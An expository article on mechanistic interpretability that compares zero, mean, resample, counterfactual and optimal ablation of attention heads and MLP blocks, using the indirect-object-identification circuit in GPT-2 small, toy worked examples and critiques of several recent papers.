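# What it shows when ablation methods disagree about a component of a neural network

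## Ablation, activation patching and the claims they test

To find out what one part of a neural network does, researchers use ablation, which means overwriting that part's output while the network runs and observing what changes. In the forum post *zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this 1*, replacing the output of one attention head in Google's small language model Gemma-2-2B with zeros cut an internal signal for repeated words by 57 per cent, while replacing it with the head's average output raised the signal by 7 per cent. The head therefore counts as driving the signal only under the first test.

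The two experiments differ only in the value that replaced the head's output. Researchers often make such choices in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which algorithms a trained network has learned. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, trace the practice to Michel and colleagues, who in 2019 zeroed the 144 attention heads of the language model BERT and found that most of them contributed little. Researchers have since ablated whole blocks, single neurons and directions in activation space (the space of the network's internal vectors). All of these are components, meaning parts of the network whose output researchers can overwrite.

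### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each layer as adding its output to a running total at each token position, called the residual stream. At any depth, the residual stream equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers.

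Two kinds of component add to it. An attention head moves information between positions: it assigns weights to the current and earlier tokens (it "attends" to them), reads from their streams in proportion, and writes the result into the stream at its own position. An MLP block, short for multi-layer perceptron, is a small network that works on each position separately. With $x$ for the stream, $h_j$ for the heads of a layer and $m$ for its MLP block, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, write one layer as

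$$x' = x + \sum_j h_j(x), \qquad x'' = x' + m(x').$$

The attention heads in a layer work in parallel and their outputs add together, so it makes sense to overwrite one head's output and leave the others unchanged.

The formula leaves out the normalisation that rescales the stream before each block reads it. In GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model that this literature usually studies, the normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. Overwriting one component's output changes the divisor, and so changes how strongly later blocks read everything that other components wrote. The later blocks also compute their own outputs from the altered stream. The measured effect of an ablation therefore includes both the loss of the component's contribution and all of these downstream changes.

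### Indirect object identification and the logit difference

Much of the evidence on ablation methods comes from one task, indirect object identification (IOI). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small performs it. The model is given a sentence missing its last word, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", and should complete it with "Mary", the indirect object.

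After the last layer, the network normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by a matrix to get a score, the logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The standard measure on IOI is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Wang and colleagues found a mean difference of 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and a gap of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The measure suits a network built from sums because, apart from the normalisation, a component that writes a fixed vector into the stream adds a fixed amount to the logit difference, whatever the other components do. Its effect on probabilities is not fixed. The longer forum version of *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a guide discussed below, notes that a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting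 probability.

GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads each. Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to a circuit, a subset of the network responsible for the task, made up of 26 heads. They sorted these into seven groups:

- Previous-token heads copy information about the first "John" to the token that follows it.
- Duplicate-token heads, active at the second "John", attend to the first and write down its position, a signal that the name has occurred twice.
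- Induction heads produce the same signal by another route, using what the previous-token heads wrote.
- S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John) carry the signal to the end of the sentence and reduce the name movers' attention to "John".
- Name movers attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.
- Negative name movers write against the name they attend to and so lower the logit difference.
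- Backup name movers take over the copying when an experimenter ablates the regular name movers.

### The replacement rules

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) uses notation that makes the methods easy to compare. Let $A(x)$ be the output of component $A$ on input $x$, and let $M_A(x, a)$ be the network's output on $x$ when $a$ replaces $A(x)$.

| Method | What the experimenter computes | Value in the component's place |
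|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | $M_A(x, 0)$ | the zero vector |
| Mean ablation | $M_A(x, \mathbb{E}_{X' \sim D}[A(X')])$ | the component's average output over a reference distribution $D$ |
| Resample ablation | $M_A(x, A(X'))$ with $X' \sim D$ | its output on another input drawn at random from $D$ |
| Counterfactual patching | $M_A(x, A(\pi(x)))$ | its output on a paired prompt $\pi(x)$ that differs only in the feature under study |
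| Gaussian noising | $M_A(\tilde{x}, A(x))$ | its normal output, put back into a run on a noised input $\tilde{x}$ |

For counterfactual patching on IOI, $\pi$ might change only "John gave a drink to" to "Mary gave a drink to", which flips the correct answer but keeps the sentence's grammar, length and two names. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares such replacements with Gaussian noising, which works in the opposite direction from the other methods in the table. The experimenter adds random noise to the vectors of the key tokens, at three times the standard deviation of the token embeddings, and then looks for components whose normal output undoes the effect of the noise.

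Zero ablation needs no data, but mean and resample ablation are undefined until the experimenter chooses a reference distribution $D$. Wang and colleagues averaged a head's output over sentences with the same structure as IOI sentences but with three unrelated names. Averaging over IOI sentences would have kept the information that some name occurs twice, which is true of every IOI sentence and is much of what the circuit computes. They averaged separately for each sentence template because the grammatical role of a given position varies between templates.

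*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) shows how much the choice of ablation method can matter. It studies neurons in GPT-2 small that adjust how confident the output is. On text that repeats itself, one such neuron had an activation of about 9. Replacing the top induction head's output with its average over the repeated half of the text lowered the neuron's activation only to about 8. An ablation based on the beginning-of-sequence token, a fixed marker at the start of the input, lowered it to about 4. The head is active throughout the repeated half, so its average output there still contains that activity.

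Ablation also involves smaller decisions. Li and Janson averaged over 20,000 samples at each token position, but IOI prompts vary in length. At the last position of the longest prompt, the average would have been that prompt's own value, so they pooled the late positions. For resample ablation, they tried several ways of aligning prompts of unequal length before choosing one. When they zeroed a component, they left the first position unchanged, reasoning that its value is the same for every input and that heads may attend to it by default.

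Even "zero ablation" doesn't specify which quantity becomes zero, so before explaining a disagreement between two papers, it is worth checking that they ran the same experiment. Standard code for an attention layer stacks the outputs of the separate heads and multiplies the stack by one output matrix. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) points out that a natural way to program the experiment is to zero a block of channels after this multiplication. The matrix has already mixed the heads by then, so the edit removes part of every head's contribution instead of isolating one head. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) uses "zero" and "mean" ablation for edits to attention scores, the raw numbers from which a head computes its weights, and its zero ablation sets the scores to minus infinity. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*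 (2025), "random ablation" replaces a head's output with that of a different, randomly chosen head, whereas resample ablation would use the same head's output on a different input.

### Noising and denoising

Activation patching means copying a component's value from one run of the network into another. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a widely used guide, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress that the direction of the copy matters. The method uses a clean prompt, on which the network shows the behaviour being studied, and a corrupted prompt, on which it does not. Noising copies a corrupted value into the clean run to test whether the behaviour breaks. Denoising copies a clean value into the corrupted run to test whether the behaviour returns. The two tests can pick out different components when one component depends on another or can stand in for it.

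The terminology is confusing. Gaussian noising corrupts the input, but the patch that follows it is a denoising patch. Heimersheim and Nanda also list "resample ablation" as a synonym for noising with a chosen prompt, while Li and Janson use the term only for a random draw.

For denoising, Zhang and Nanda report the share of the lost logit difference that a patch recovers:

$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

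A score of 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. The forum version of the guide describes a weakness of this score. The corrupted network usually prefers the wrong name, so a patch that only damages the network and flattens its preferences will also raise the logit difference. Looking at the two logits separately shows when this has happened.

Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer patching with corrupted prompts to zero or mean ablation, because the experimenter can choose what to vary. Their example is the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Zeroing a component may reduce performance because it handles English, landmarks, or statements about places. Patching from "The Louvre is in" tests only for the landmark, and patching from an Italian version of the sentence tests for the language. On IOI, swapping in new names while keeping the pattern of repetition locates the components that represent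 the names. Changing the second "John" to "Alice", so that no name repeats, locates those that depend on the repetition. A component unaffected by the change will not show up, however much the network relies on it for something else.

### Four claims

Researchers bring at least four different claims to these experiments, and a verdict from an ablation is always a verdict on one of them.

The weakest claim is that the network needs the component at all. Zero ablation comes closest to testing this. Components only add to the residual stream, as García-Carrasco and colleagues observe, so setting a component's output to zero amounts to deleting it. A drop in performance may then reflect the loss of anything the component supplies, including a term that is the same for every input.

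A more interesting claim is that the component carries information specific to the input. Mean ablation tests this claim because it replaces the component's output with a fixed vector, which preserves whatever was constant across the reference distribution. Resample ablation and counterfactual patching also test it, the latter for a single named feature. The two Gemma results need not contradict each other, because a head can supply something the signal depends on without supplying anything that varies from one test sentence to the next.

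Testing the claim that the component is enough to restore the behaviour calls for denoising. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns against the common inference from "changing these components changes the behaviour" to "these components are the mechanism", since other pathways may produce the behaviour equally well. It recommends patching in both directions as a partial remedy. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a version of the point for a simplified one-block model in which the ablation edits the weights. In that model, the effect of a patch depends on how much the component's value differs between two prompts, while the effect of an ablation depends on how large the value is on one prompt. Without further assumptions, neither quantity bounds the other. If several components each carry enough of a difference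 to flip the output, patching any one of them flips it, but ablating any one of them may not.

The strongest claim is that the component belongs to a circuit that works alone. Experimenters test it by ablating everything outside the proposed circuit and measuring how much of the behaviour remains, which is called faithfulness. With mean ablation of all the other heads, the IOI circuit kept 87 per cent of the full network's logit difference. Testing one component at a time gives weak evidence for this kind of claim. If patching a head moves the logit difference by 0.5, the head may contribute a different amount once an upstream head has changed. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows that patching single components generally cannot establish whether it does.

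Passing some of these tests does not justify stronger claims about what a component does. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) zeroed five attention heads in the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which damaged its arithmetic with clock times. Restoring the normal output of the leading head at the prompt positions repaired 82 per cent of the damage. Copying that head's output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, but a control patch from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.338. The ablation result could not have shown that the head was passing on general context from the prompt rather than a signal to add or subtract.

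## What each replacement value removes and what it inserts

When two ablation methods give different verdicts on the same component by the same metric, the cause must lie in the values they insert. To compare them, it helps to split the component's output into a constant part and a varying part:

$$a(x) = \mu + d(x)$$

Here $\mu$ is the component's average output over a reference distribution, and $d(x)$ is how much its output on input $x$ differs from that average.

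### The constant part and the varying part

*Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) studies attention heads that become active when developers train language models to reason. It uses this split to explain why zero and mean ablation measure different things. Zero ablation removes both $\mu$ and $d(x)$, while mean ablation removes only $d(x)$.

Resample ablation keeps $\mu$ but replaces $d(x)$ with $d(x')$, the variation from another input. Counterfactual patching does the same with the paired prompt as $x'$, so it changes only the part of $d(x)$ that depends on the feature under study. Both methods replace true information with false information. For example, after resampling, a head that should copy "Mary" may copy a name from another sentence. Li and Janson call the harm from such false information spoofing.

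What counts as constant depends on the reference distribution. Suppose the component averages $\mu_T$ on the prompts under test but $\mu_D$ on the reference distribution. If $d(x)$ now stands for the departure from $\mu_T$, mean ablation changes the output by

$$\mu_D - a(x) = (\mu_D - \mu_T) - d(x).$$

Replacing a component's output with its mean $\mu_D$ over a different reference distribution $D$ removes the variation and also shifts the constant part of the output. Sometimes the shift is intended, as when Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences without a repeated name. If $D$ is badly matched, the shift is accidental, and mean ablation starts to resemble zero ablation, where $\mu_D = 0$.

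Park and colleagues had trouble finding a reference distribution because their models solve competition mathematics in long free-form answers, and the prompts vary in length, subject and stage of reasoning. In a pilot on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, they took one set of five heads from the reasoning model's circuit and another from the base model's circuit, and replaced each set with the heads' averages at each position. Replacing either set lowered the score on the AMC, a US school mathematics competition, from about 60 to about 50. Since mean ablation barely separated the two sets, they used zero ablation for the main experiments. Zeroing reasoning heads lowered the AMC score from 66.2 to 59.0, while zeroing base-model heads lowered it to 53.0 and zeroing heads from a circuit for trivia questions lowered it to 0.

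The wider spread doesn't make zero ablation the better measure, because the two sets in the pilot may carry equally useful information about the problem, and equal drops would then be correct. Zeroing the trivia heads cut the small model's mathematics score to 0, which suggests that those heads supply something the model needs on every input, quite possibly a constant. But in the 7-billion-parameter version, zeroing the trivia heads lowered the score from 81.9 to 79.5. Park and colleagues treat a large drop only as evidence that the model needs the heads under complete removal.

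### A worked example

A toy model shows how far the verdicts can diverge when nothing complicated is going on. Each input has a label $s$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ equally often. The model answers $+1$ when its logit difference $L$ is positive and $-1$ when it is negative. The component outputs $a = 10 + s$, so its constant part is 10 and its varying part is $s$. The rest of the network contributes $3s - 10$, which gives

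$$L = 3s + a - 10.$$

The $-10$ cancels the component's constant, and training could easily produce such an offset in a real network. On clean inputs $L = 4s$, so the model is always right. Multiplying $L$ by $s$ puts both labels on one scale. The resulting margin $sL$ is positive when the answer is correct, and it is always 4 on clean inputs.

| Value in the component's place | Margin when $s=+1$ | Margin when $s=-1$ | Average margin | Accuracy |
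|---|---|---|---|---|
| its own output, $10+s$ | 4 | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| the average, 10 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| the output on a random input | 4 or 2 | 4 or 2 | 3 | 100% |
| the output for the opposite label, $10-s$ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| zero | −7 | 13 | 3 | 50% |

Mean ablation removes the one unit of evidence that the component supplied. Resampling causes no loss when the random input has the same label. When the input has the other label, resampling causes a loss of two units, because it removes one unit of true evidence and inserts one unit of false evidence. Substituting the opposite value always causes a loss of two units.

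Zero ablation also removes the constant. That leaves $L = 3s - 10$, which is negative for either label, so the model outputs $-1$ for every input and is right half the time.

The component contributes 1 of the 4 units of average margin under zero, mean and resample ablation alike. But when measured by accuracy, it is dispensable under mean and resample ablation and indispensable under zero ablation. The average margin doesn't reflect this damage because the shift of $-10$ lowers the margin on half of the inputs by as much as it raises it on the other half. A comparison of two methods should therefore use more than one metric, or at least measure the effect on each class of input separately.

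Mean and resample ablation can also disagree. If the rest of the network supplied much weaker evidence, $0.5s$ instead of $3s$, the clean margin would be 1.5. Mean ablation would lower it to 0.5 and leave accuracy at 100 per cent. Resampling would give margins of 1.5 or −0.5, which still average 0.5, but accuracy would fall to 50 per cent. Inserting the opposite value would give −0.5 every time and reduce accuracy to 0.

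The averages match because, when the measured output depends linearly on the component's output, averaging the results over many random donors gives the same answer as inserting the average donor once. Accuracy and probability are not linear in the component's output, and in a real network the logit difference isn't either, because later layers process that output nonlinearly.

### Ablation as a dose

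Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all the replacement values on a single scale. They tested four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on classifying statements as true or false. Each true statement had a partner that differed only in the asserted fact. In each model, they found one or two neurons that together accounted for slightly more than half of the verdict.

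Let such a neuron have activation $a(x)$ on a prompt and $a(x')$ on its partner. Let $m$ be the midpoint of the two values and $\Delta = a(x') - a(x)$ the contrast between them. Overwriting the neuron with a value $v$ then amounts to a dose of

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}.$$

The dose is $+1$ at the neuron's own value, $-1$ at the partner's value, and 0 at the midpoint, which supports neither verdict. If the dose is above $+1$ or below $-1$, the replacement value lies outside the range between the two natural values.

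In the worked example, the midpoint is 10, the contrast has size 2, and the margin is $3 + \lambda$ for every replacement. Mean ablation gives a dose of 0, resampling gives $+1$ or $-1$, and the opposite value gives $-1$. Zero ablation gives $-10$ when $s = +1$ and $+10$ when $s = -1$. A dose of $+10$ is ten times the component's true signal, so on half the inputs zero ablation in effect amplifies the evidence it was meant to delete.

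Zero ablation gives a dose of $2m/\Delta$ in general, which is neutral only if the midpoint is zero. The dose of mean ablation depends on the mix of labels in the reference distribution. Ahmad and colleagues show that if a fraction $q$ of the reference inputs have the same label as the prompt, the dose averages $2q - 1$. In the example, a reference distribution with three quarters of its inputs at $s = +1$ has a mean of 10.5. The dose is then $+0.5$ on inputs with $s = +1$ and $-0.5$ on the others, so mean ablation favours one answer even though it looks neutral.

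Resampling from a balanced pool roughly amounts to leaving the component alone half the time and inverting it the other half. The doses should then have a variance of at least 1, and Ahmad and colleagues measured variances between 1.35 and 2.48.

Their measurements also show that the dose from mean ablation varies widely from prompt to prompt, reaching 5.1 in absolute value on single pairs. For two of the name movers on IOI in GPT-2 small, the median dose was almost exactly 0, but the dose fell outside the range from $-1$ to $+1$ on 8 per cent of pairs for one head and 40 per cent for the other.

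These figures overstate the problem somewhat. The dose has the contrast as its denominator, so it becomes large whenever a neuron's two activations are nearly equal, even if the inserted value is close to both. The neuron contributes little to the verdict on such a pair. The change in output depends on the distance between the old and new values, and the margin equals $3 + \lambda$ in the example only because every pair has the same contrast. The scale also fits single neurons better than whole heads, because a head outputs a vector, and neither the zero vector nor the average usually lies on the line joining its two natural outputs.

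The scale does bring out something that all the constant replacements have in common. Zero and the average ignore the prompt's label, and a randomly drawn value is unrelated to it. After any of these ablations the component carries no information about the label, and Ahmad and colleagues point out that such an ablation can remove the component's signal but cannot reverse it. Zero and mean ablation remove exactly the same information in the example, since both leave $3s$ behind, and the whole difference between them is a constant shift. To make the component argue for the wrong answer on every input, the experimenter has to insert a different value for each label, as counterfactual patching does. (Ahmad and colleagues built the scale mainly to show that some later components push back in proportion to the dose.)

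### Swapping compared with zeroing

If zeroing and resampling harm a component's function in different ways, the gap between their effects may reveal what kind of component it is. Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, measure this gap by running both ablations on the same component with the same prompts. They reason that a component can matter because it carries content that differs from prompt to prompt, or because later computation breaks down without it. Resampling from another prompt should do the most harm to the first kind, and zeroing should do the most harm to the second, which later layers need regardless of its content.

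Their main test uses CounterFact, a collection of factual prompts that each come with a correct answer and a false one. Write $Y$ for the logit difference between the two. The components are the 12 attention blocks and 12 MLP blocks of GPT-2 small, and the experimenters overwrite a block's output only at the last token of the prompt. The swap is a resample ablation with a restricted draw. The donor comes from the ten prompts most similar to the original in their value of $Y$ and in the size of each layer's direct contribution to the logits. For each block, Guo and colleagues compute

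$$ST_{\text{swap}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(Y - Y_{\text{swap}})^2\big]}{2\operatorname{Var}(Y)}, \qquad ST_{\text{zero}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(Y - Y_{\text{zero}})^2\big]}{2\operatorname{Var}(Y)}, \qquad \delta = ST_{\text{swap}} - ST_{\text{zero}}.$$

The outputs on two unrelated prompts differ by $2\operatorname{Var}(Y)$ in mean square, so with this denominator an index of 1 means that overwriting one block changes the output as much as replacing the entire prompt. If $\delta$ is positive, inserting wrong content does more harm than removing the content, and Guo and colleagues interpret the block as a content channel. If $\delta$ is negative, removing the content does more harm, and they interpret the block as a deletion-sensitive substrate.

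Guo and colleagues also use the indices to catch invalid experiments. The formula comes from Sobol's method of sensitivity analysis, in which an index of this kind cannot exceed 1 if the inputs vary independently. The researchers therefore flag any block with an index above 1 and do not interpret it. In GPT-2 small, they flagged 3 of the 72 combinations of block and task. All three involved first-layer blocks, and none involved factual recall.

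On factual recall, the first layer's MLP block stood out with a swap index of 0.181, between three and four times that of the next block. Swapping moved the output 2.31 times as much as zeroing, and the difference $\delta$ was 0.103. For the prompt "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", inserting this block's output from "Cologne Carnival can be found in" moved the correct answer, "Yahoo", from first to 95th in the model's predictions. On the usual importance scores, the block ranked only 9th of 24 by zero ablation, 11th by direct contribution to the logits, and 13th by a gradient-based approximation to patching.

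### What kind of content the donor supplies

Guo and colleagues varied the donor to find out what information the first MLP block carries. They took 47 subjects that appear in CounterFact with at least three relations and drew donors that shared the original prompt's subject, its relation, or neither. This makes the swap similar to counterfactual patching, because it holds one feature fixed while the other changes.

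When both the subject and the relation differed, the first MLP block had a swap index of 0.214. Sharing the subject lowered it only to 0.172, but sharing the relation lowered it to 0.081. For the attention block in layer 9 (of layers numbered 0 to 11), sharing the subject cut the index from 0.067 to 0.014, while sharing the relation made little difference. Guo and colleagues conclude that the early block carries the relation, such as "is a citizen of" as opposed to "performs", and the late block retrieves facts about the subject. When they split the late attention blocks into heads, head 8 of layer 9 had the highest index. Earlier research on factual recall had also singled out that head.

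The result for the late block is convincing because it agrees with others' findings from different methods. The result for the early block has a more mundane explanation. At the last position, the first MLP block can read only the last token and whatever the first attention block has just added. Prompts for the same relation tend to end with the same word, so a donor with the same relation often supplies nearly the same value. The block may carry little more than the fact that the prompt ends with "by" rather than "in".

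The effect also varied widely between relations. Ownership prompts such as the Yahoo example had an index of 0.93, the highest Guo and colleagues give for any relation, while half of the 22 relations they tested had an index of 0.10 or below. The donor's content did not have to be relevant to factual recall, since a value from an IOI sentence did as much damage (0.196) as one from a matched factual prompt (0.181). Gaussian noise did about half as much (0.101).

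On IOI, the pattern reversed. The attention blocks in layers 9 and 10 had strongly positive differences, 0.446 and 0.237, while the first MLP block had a difference of −0.122. Guo and colleagues take this as evidence that a component's role depends on the task. The wording of the prompts could also produce the reversal. IOI sentences typically end in "to", so the first MLP block's output at that position hardly varies between them. Replacing that output with a nearly identical value can't change the result much, while zeroing removes the output entirely.

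Guo and colleagues repeated the factual test on a larger model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The first MLP block again had a positive difference, with a swap effect 5.37 times the zero effect. The first attention block had the largest swap effect in Qwen, but its difference was strongly negative. When they compare the two models, they describe this attention block as Qwen's dominant factual component, although by their own rule it is a substrate.

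### Whether the sign can bear the interpretation

The reading of $\delta$ rests on a simplified model, which assumes that the output depends linearly on the component and that donors are independent of the prompts they replace. Let $\mu$ now be the constant part of the component's contribution to the output, $d(x)$ the varying part, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of $d(x)$. Swapping changes the output by $d(x') - d(x)$, the difference of two independent draws, which has a mean square of $2\sigma^2$. Zeroing changes it by $-\mu - d(x)$, with a mean square of $\mu^2 + \sigma^2$. Guo and colleagues derive equivalent formulas for these two cases but not for mean ablation. Mean ablation changes the output by $-d(x)$, with a mean square of $\sigma^2$, a calculation that is new here.

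| Value in the component's place | Mean squared change | In the worked example | Index in the worked example |
|---|---|---|---|
| output on another input | $2\sigma^2$ | 2 | 0.06 |
| zero | $\mu^2 + \sigma^2$ | 101 | 3.16 |
| average | $\sigma^2$ | 1 | 0.03 |

The indices in the last column, also calculated here, use the raw logit difference $L$, which has a variance of 16. Guo and colleagues' $Y$ corresponds to the margin, which is 4 on every clean input in the example. The margin therefore has zero variance, and indices based on it would be undefined.

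The model supports their reading for swap and zero ablation. The difference $\delta$ is proportional to $\sigma^2 - \mu^2$, so it is positive when the variation in the component's contribution is larger than its constant part. The component in the worked example has a large constant part and a $\delta$ of −3.09, which clearly makes it a substrate.

Because zero is only one way to delete a component, Guo and colleagues repeated the comparison using mean ablation. The difference between swap and mean was still positive, at 0.067 for the first MLP block and 0.011 for the attention block in layer 9, and they concluded that their classification does not depend on the method of deletion. But the expected squared change from a swap, $2\sigma^2$, exceeds the change from mean ablation, $\sigma^2$, for any component that varies at all. The component in the worked example also passes this check (0.06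 against 0.03), even though its constant is ten times the size of its variation. A positive difference was therefore nearly certain in advance, so it supports their conclusion much less than it appears to.

Matching donors could in principle lower the swap index, because a swap changes less when the donor's contribution resembles the original's. With a correlation above one half, the swap index would fall below the mean index. The data show no sign of such an effect. When Guo and colleagues varied the donor pool from the single nearest prompt to the entire set, the swap index of the first MLP block moved between 0.124 and 0.189 without any trend. The swap indices are also roughly twice the mean indices. Doubling the mean indices gives 0.206 for the first MLP block and 0.054 for the attention block in layer 9. The measured swap indices on the same pairs were 0.170 and 0.038, and other draws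 of donors gave up to 0.202 and 0.057.

The zero index does not fit the linear model, under which zeroing must change the output at least as much as inserting the average, since $\mu^2$ cannot be negative. The published differences imply a zero index of 0.078 for the first MLP block, below its mean index of 0.103. For the attention block in layer 9, they imply a zero index of 0.009, below the mean index of 0.027 and its confidence interval of 0.022 to 0.033. The linear model also gives a swap-to-zero ratio of $2\sigma^2/(\mu^2 + \sigma^2)$, which can't exceed 2, but Guo and colleagues measured 2.31 in GPT-2 small and 5.37 in Qwen.

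Their theory allows for errors from nonlinearity and from variation in what they call the substrate, so these figures don't contradict the theorem, but they do show that the errors are too large to ignore. When Guo and colleagues held the late blocks at their clean outputs, 82 per cent of the effect of swapping the first MLP block disappeared, so most of that effect passes through later blocks, which are not linear. The odd order of zero and mean may arise because the average of this block's outputs over prompts with different last words corresponds to no word, and later blocks may handle such a blend worse than a zero output.

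The swap-zero comparison still shows that replacing the block's value with its value from another prompt changes GPT-2 small's output more than replacing it with zero does. It doesn't show how large the block's constant part is, so it doesn't settle whether the block is a channel for content in the sense of the model.

The flag for an index above 1 has a similar weakness. It is somewhat justified for swaps, because a swap imitates the independent redrawing in Sobol's method. But zero ablation doesn't draw its replacement value from a distribution, and the linear model puts no limit on $\mu^2$. In the worked example, the zero index of 3.16 would trigger the flag even though the network has no nonlinearity. The component would be excluded only because its constant is large, so applying the flag to zero ablation removes the clearest substrates.

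### Rankings, metrics and the pruning test

Guo and colleagues rank the first MLP block 1st by swap and 9th by zero ablation, partly because the two rankings use different metrics. The swap ranking uses the mean squared change in $Y$. Their definition of the zero ranking uses the average drop in the logit difference, which lets gains on some prompts cancel losses on others. In the worked example, zeroing the component gives an average drop of 1, as mean ablation does, but a mean squared change about a hundred times as large as mean ablation's.

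The first MLP block also ranks first by squared zero index. Its zero index is about 0.078. Every other block has a swap index of at most a third of 0.181, and no block has a $\delta$ below −0.007, so none of their zero indices can be much above 0.067. Guo and colleagues mention in the caption to their mean-ablation check that the block ranks first under swap, mean and zero ablation. The block's effect was therefore visible under zero ablation before the averaging hid it.

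They also tested whether the swap ranking finds useful blocks. They kept the top-ranked blocks and zeroed all the others at the last position. They then measured accuracy, meaning how often the correct answer still outscored the false one, and the share of the logit difference that remained. The intact model's accuracy was 91.2 per cent. Each cell gives accuracy, then the remaining share of the logit difference.

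| Blocks kept, of 24 | Swap ranking | Zero ranking | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70.0%, 78.5% | 57.4%, 26.4% | 59.5%, 26.7% |
| 4 | 75.4%, 50.2% | 78.0%, 44.9% | 63.1%, 35.6% |
| 8 | 81.6%, 76.4% | 81.4%, 63.6% | 67.7%, 40.0% |

With two blocks, the swap ranking does much better than the zero ranking. It selects the first MLP block and the attention block in layer 9, while the zero ranking's pair does no better than a random pair. With four blocks, the zero ranking has higher accuracy. With eight, the two are equally accurate, but the swap ranking preserves more of the logit difference. The rankings use different metrics as well as different replacement values, so the test doesn't show which of these differences explains the swap ranking's lead. A fair comparison would rank the blocks by squared change under both ablations.

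Going from two blocks to four under the swap ranking also lowered the share of the logit difference that survived from 78.5 to 50.2 per cent. Choosing blocks by their individual importance evidently doesn't produce a good set. Guo and colleagues suggest that the larger set may lack blocks that the others depend on, such as the first attention block.

They also present the test as a way of shrinking the model, and calculate that keeping eight blocks removes 43.6 per cent of its parameters. The experiment as they describe it doesn't support this, because they zeroed the blocks only at the last position. The same blocks still ran at every earlier position, so the model still needs their parameters.

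## How far the methods differ on single components, and whether one is correct

The comparison of swapping with zeroing covered 24 blocks of GPT-2 small. Li and Janson used IOI prompts to run six ablation methods on the same model's 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks. They argue that the right way to measure a component's importance is optimal ablation, one of the six, which replaces the component's output with the constant that least harms the model's performance.

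### The argument for an optimal constant

Li and Janson ask what the best performance is that the model could have achieved on a task without the component. They then give each part of the question an exact meaning. Performance means closeness to the full model's own predictions. If $p(y)$ is the probability that the full model gives to token $y$ and $q(y)$ is the probability after ablation, the loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

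$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_y p(y)\,\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)},$$

which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. "Without the component" means that the replacement value carries no information about the current input, while everything else in the model stays fixed.

An ablation is total if the inserted value is statistically independent of the input, as in zero, mean and resample ablation. Counterfactual patching is only a partial ablation, because the donor prompt depends on the original. For IOI, Li and Janson built the donor prompt by replacing the names with other random names, so the patched value still reflects the wording of the sentence.

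Replacing a component's output can do harm by deletion, which removes true information about the input, and by spoofing, which inserts misleading information. Spoofing can make the network treat the input as a different one, or can conflict with what other components supply. Li and Janson give the example of a classifier that has two possible inputs, one for each label, and relies on a single component to tell them apart. Without that component's information, a sensible classifier gives each label a probability of one half, and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If the experimenter instead inserts the component's value from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of one, and the loss is infinite.

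The case for optimal ablation rests on a short proof. Let $g(a)$ be the average loss over the task when the constant $a$ replaces the component's output:

$$g(a) = \mathbb{E}_X\big[\mathcal{L}(M_A(X,a),\,M(X))\big], \qquad a^* = \arg\min_a\, g(a).$$

No total ablation can have a lower loss than inserting the constant $a^*$. Any total ablation inserts some value $V$ that is independent of the input $X$, so we can hold $V$ fixed, average over the inputs, and then average over $V$. The ablation's loss is therefore $\mathbb{E}_V[g(V)]$, which is at least $g(a^*)$ because $g(V) \ge g(a^*)$ for every possible $V$. The mean is the optimal constant when the output depends linearly on the component and the loss is squared distance. In general no formula gives $a^*$, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

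### Six methods on IOI

The gap in the table is the average loss that an ablation causes. "Mean, other names" averages the component's output over the prompts with exchanged names. A method with a rank correlation of 1 would put the components in the same order of importance as counterfactual patching does.

| Method | Gap, averaged over components | Optimal gap as a share of this gap, median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual patching |
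|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean, other names | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

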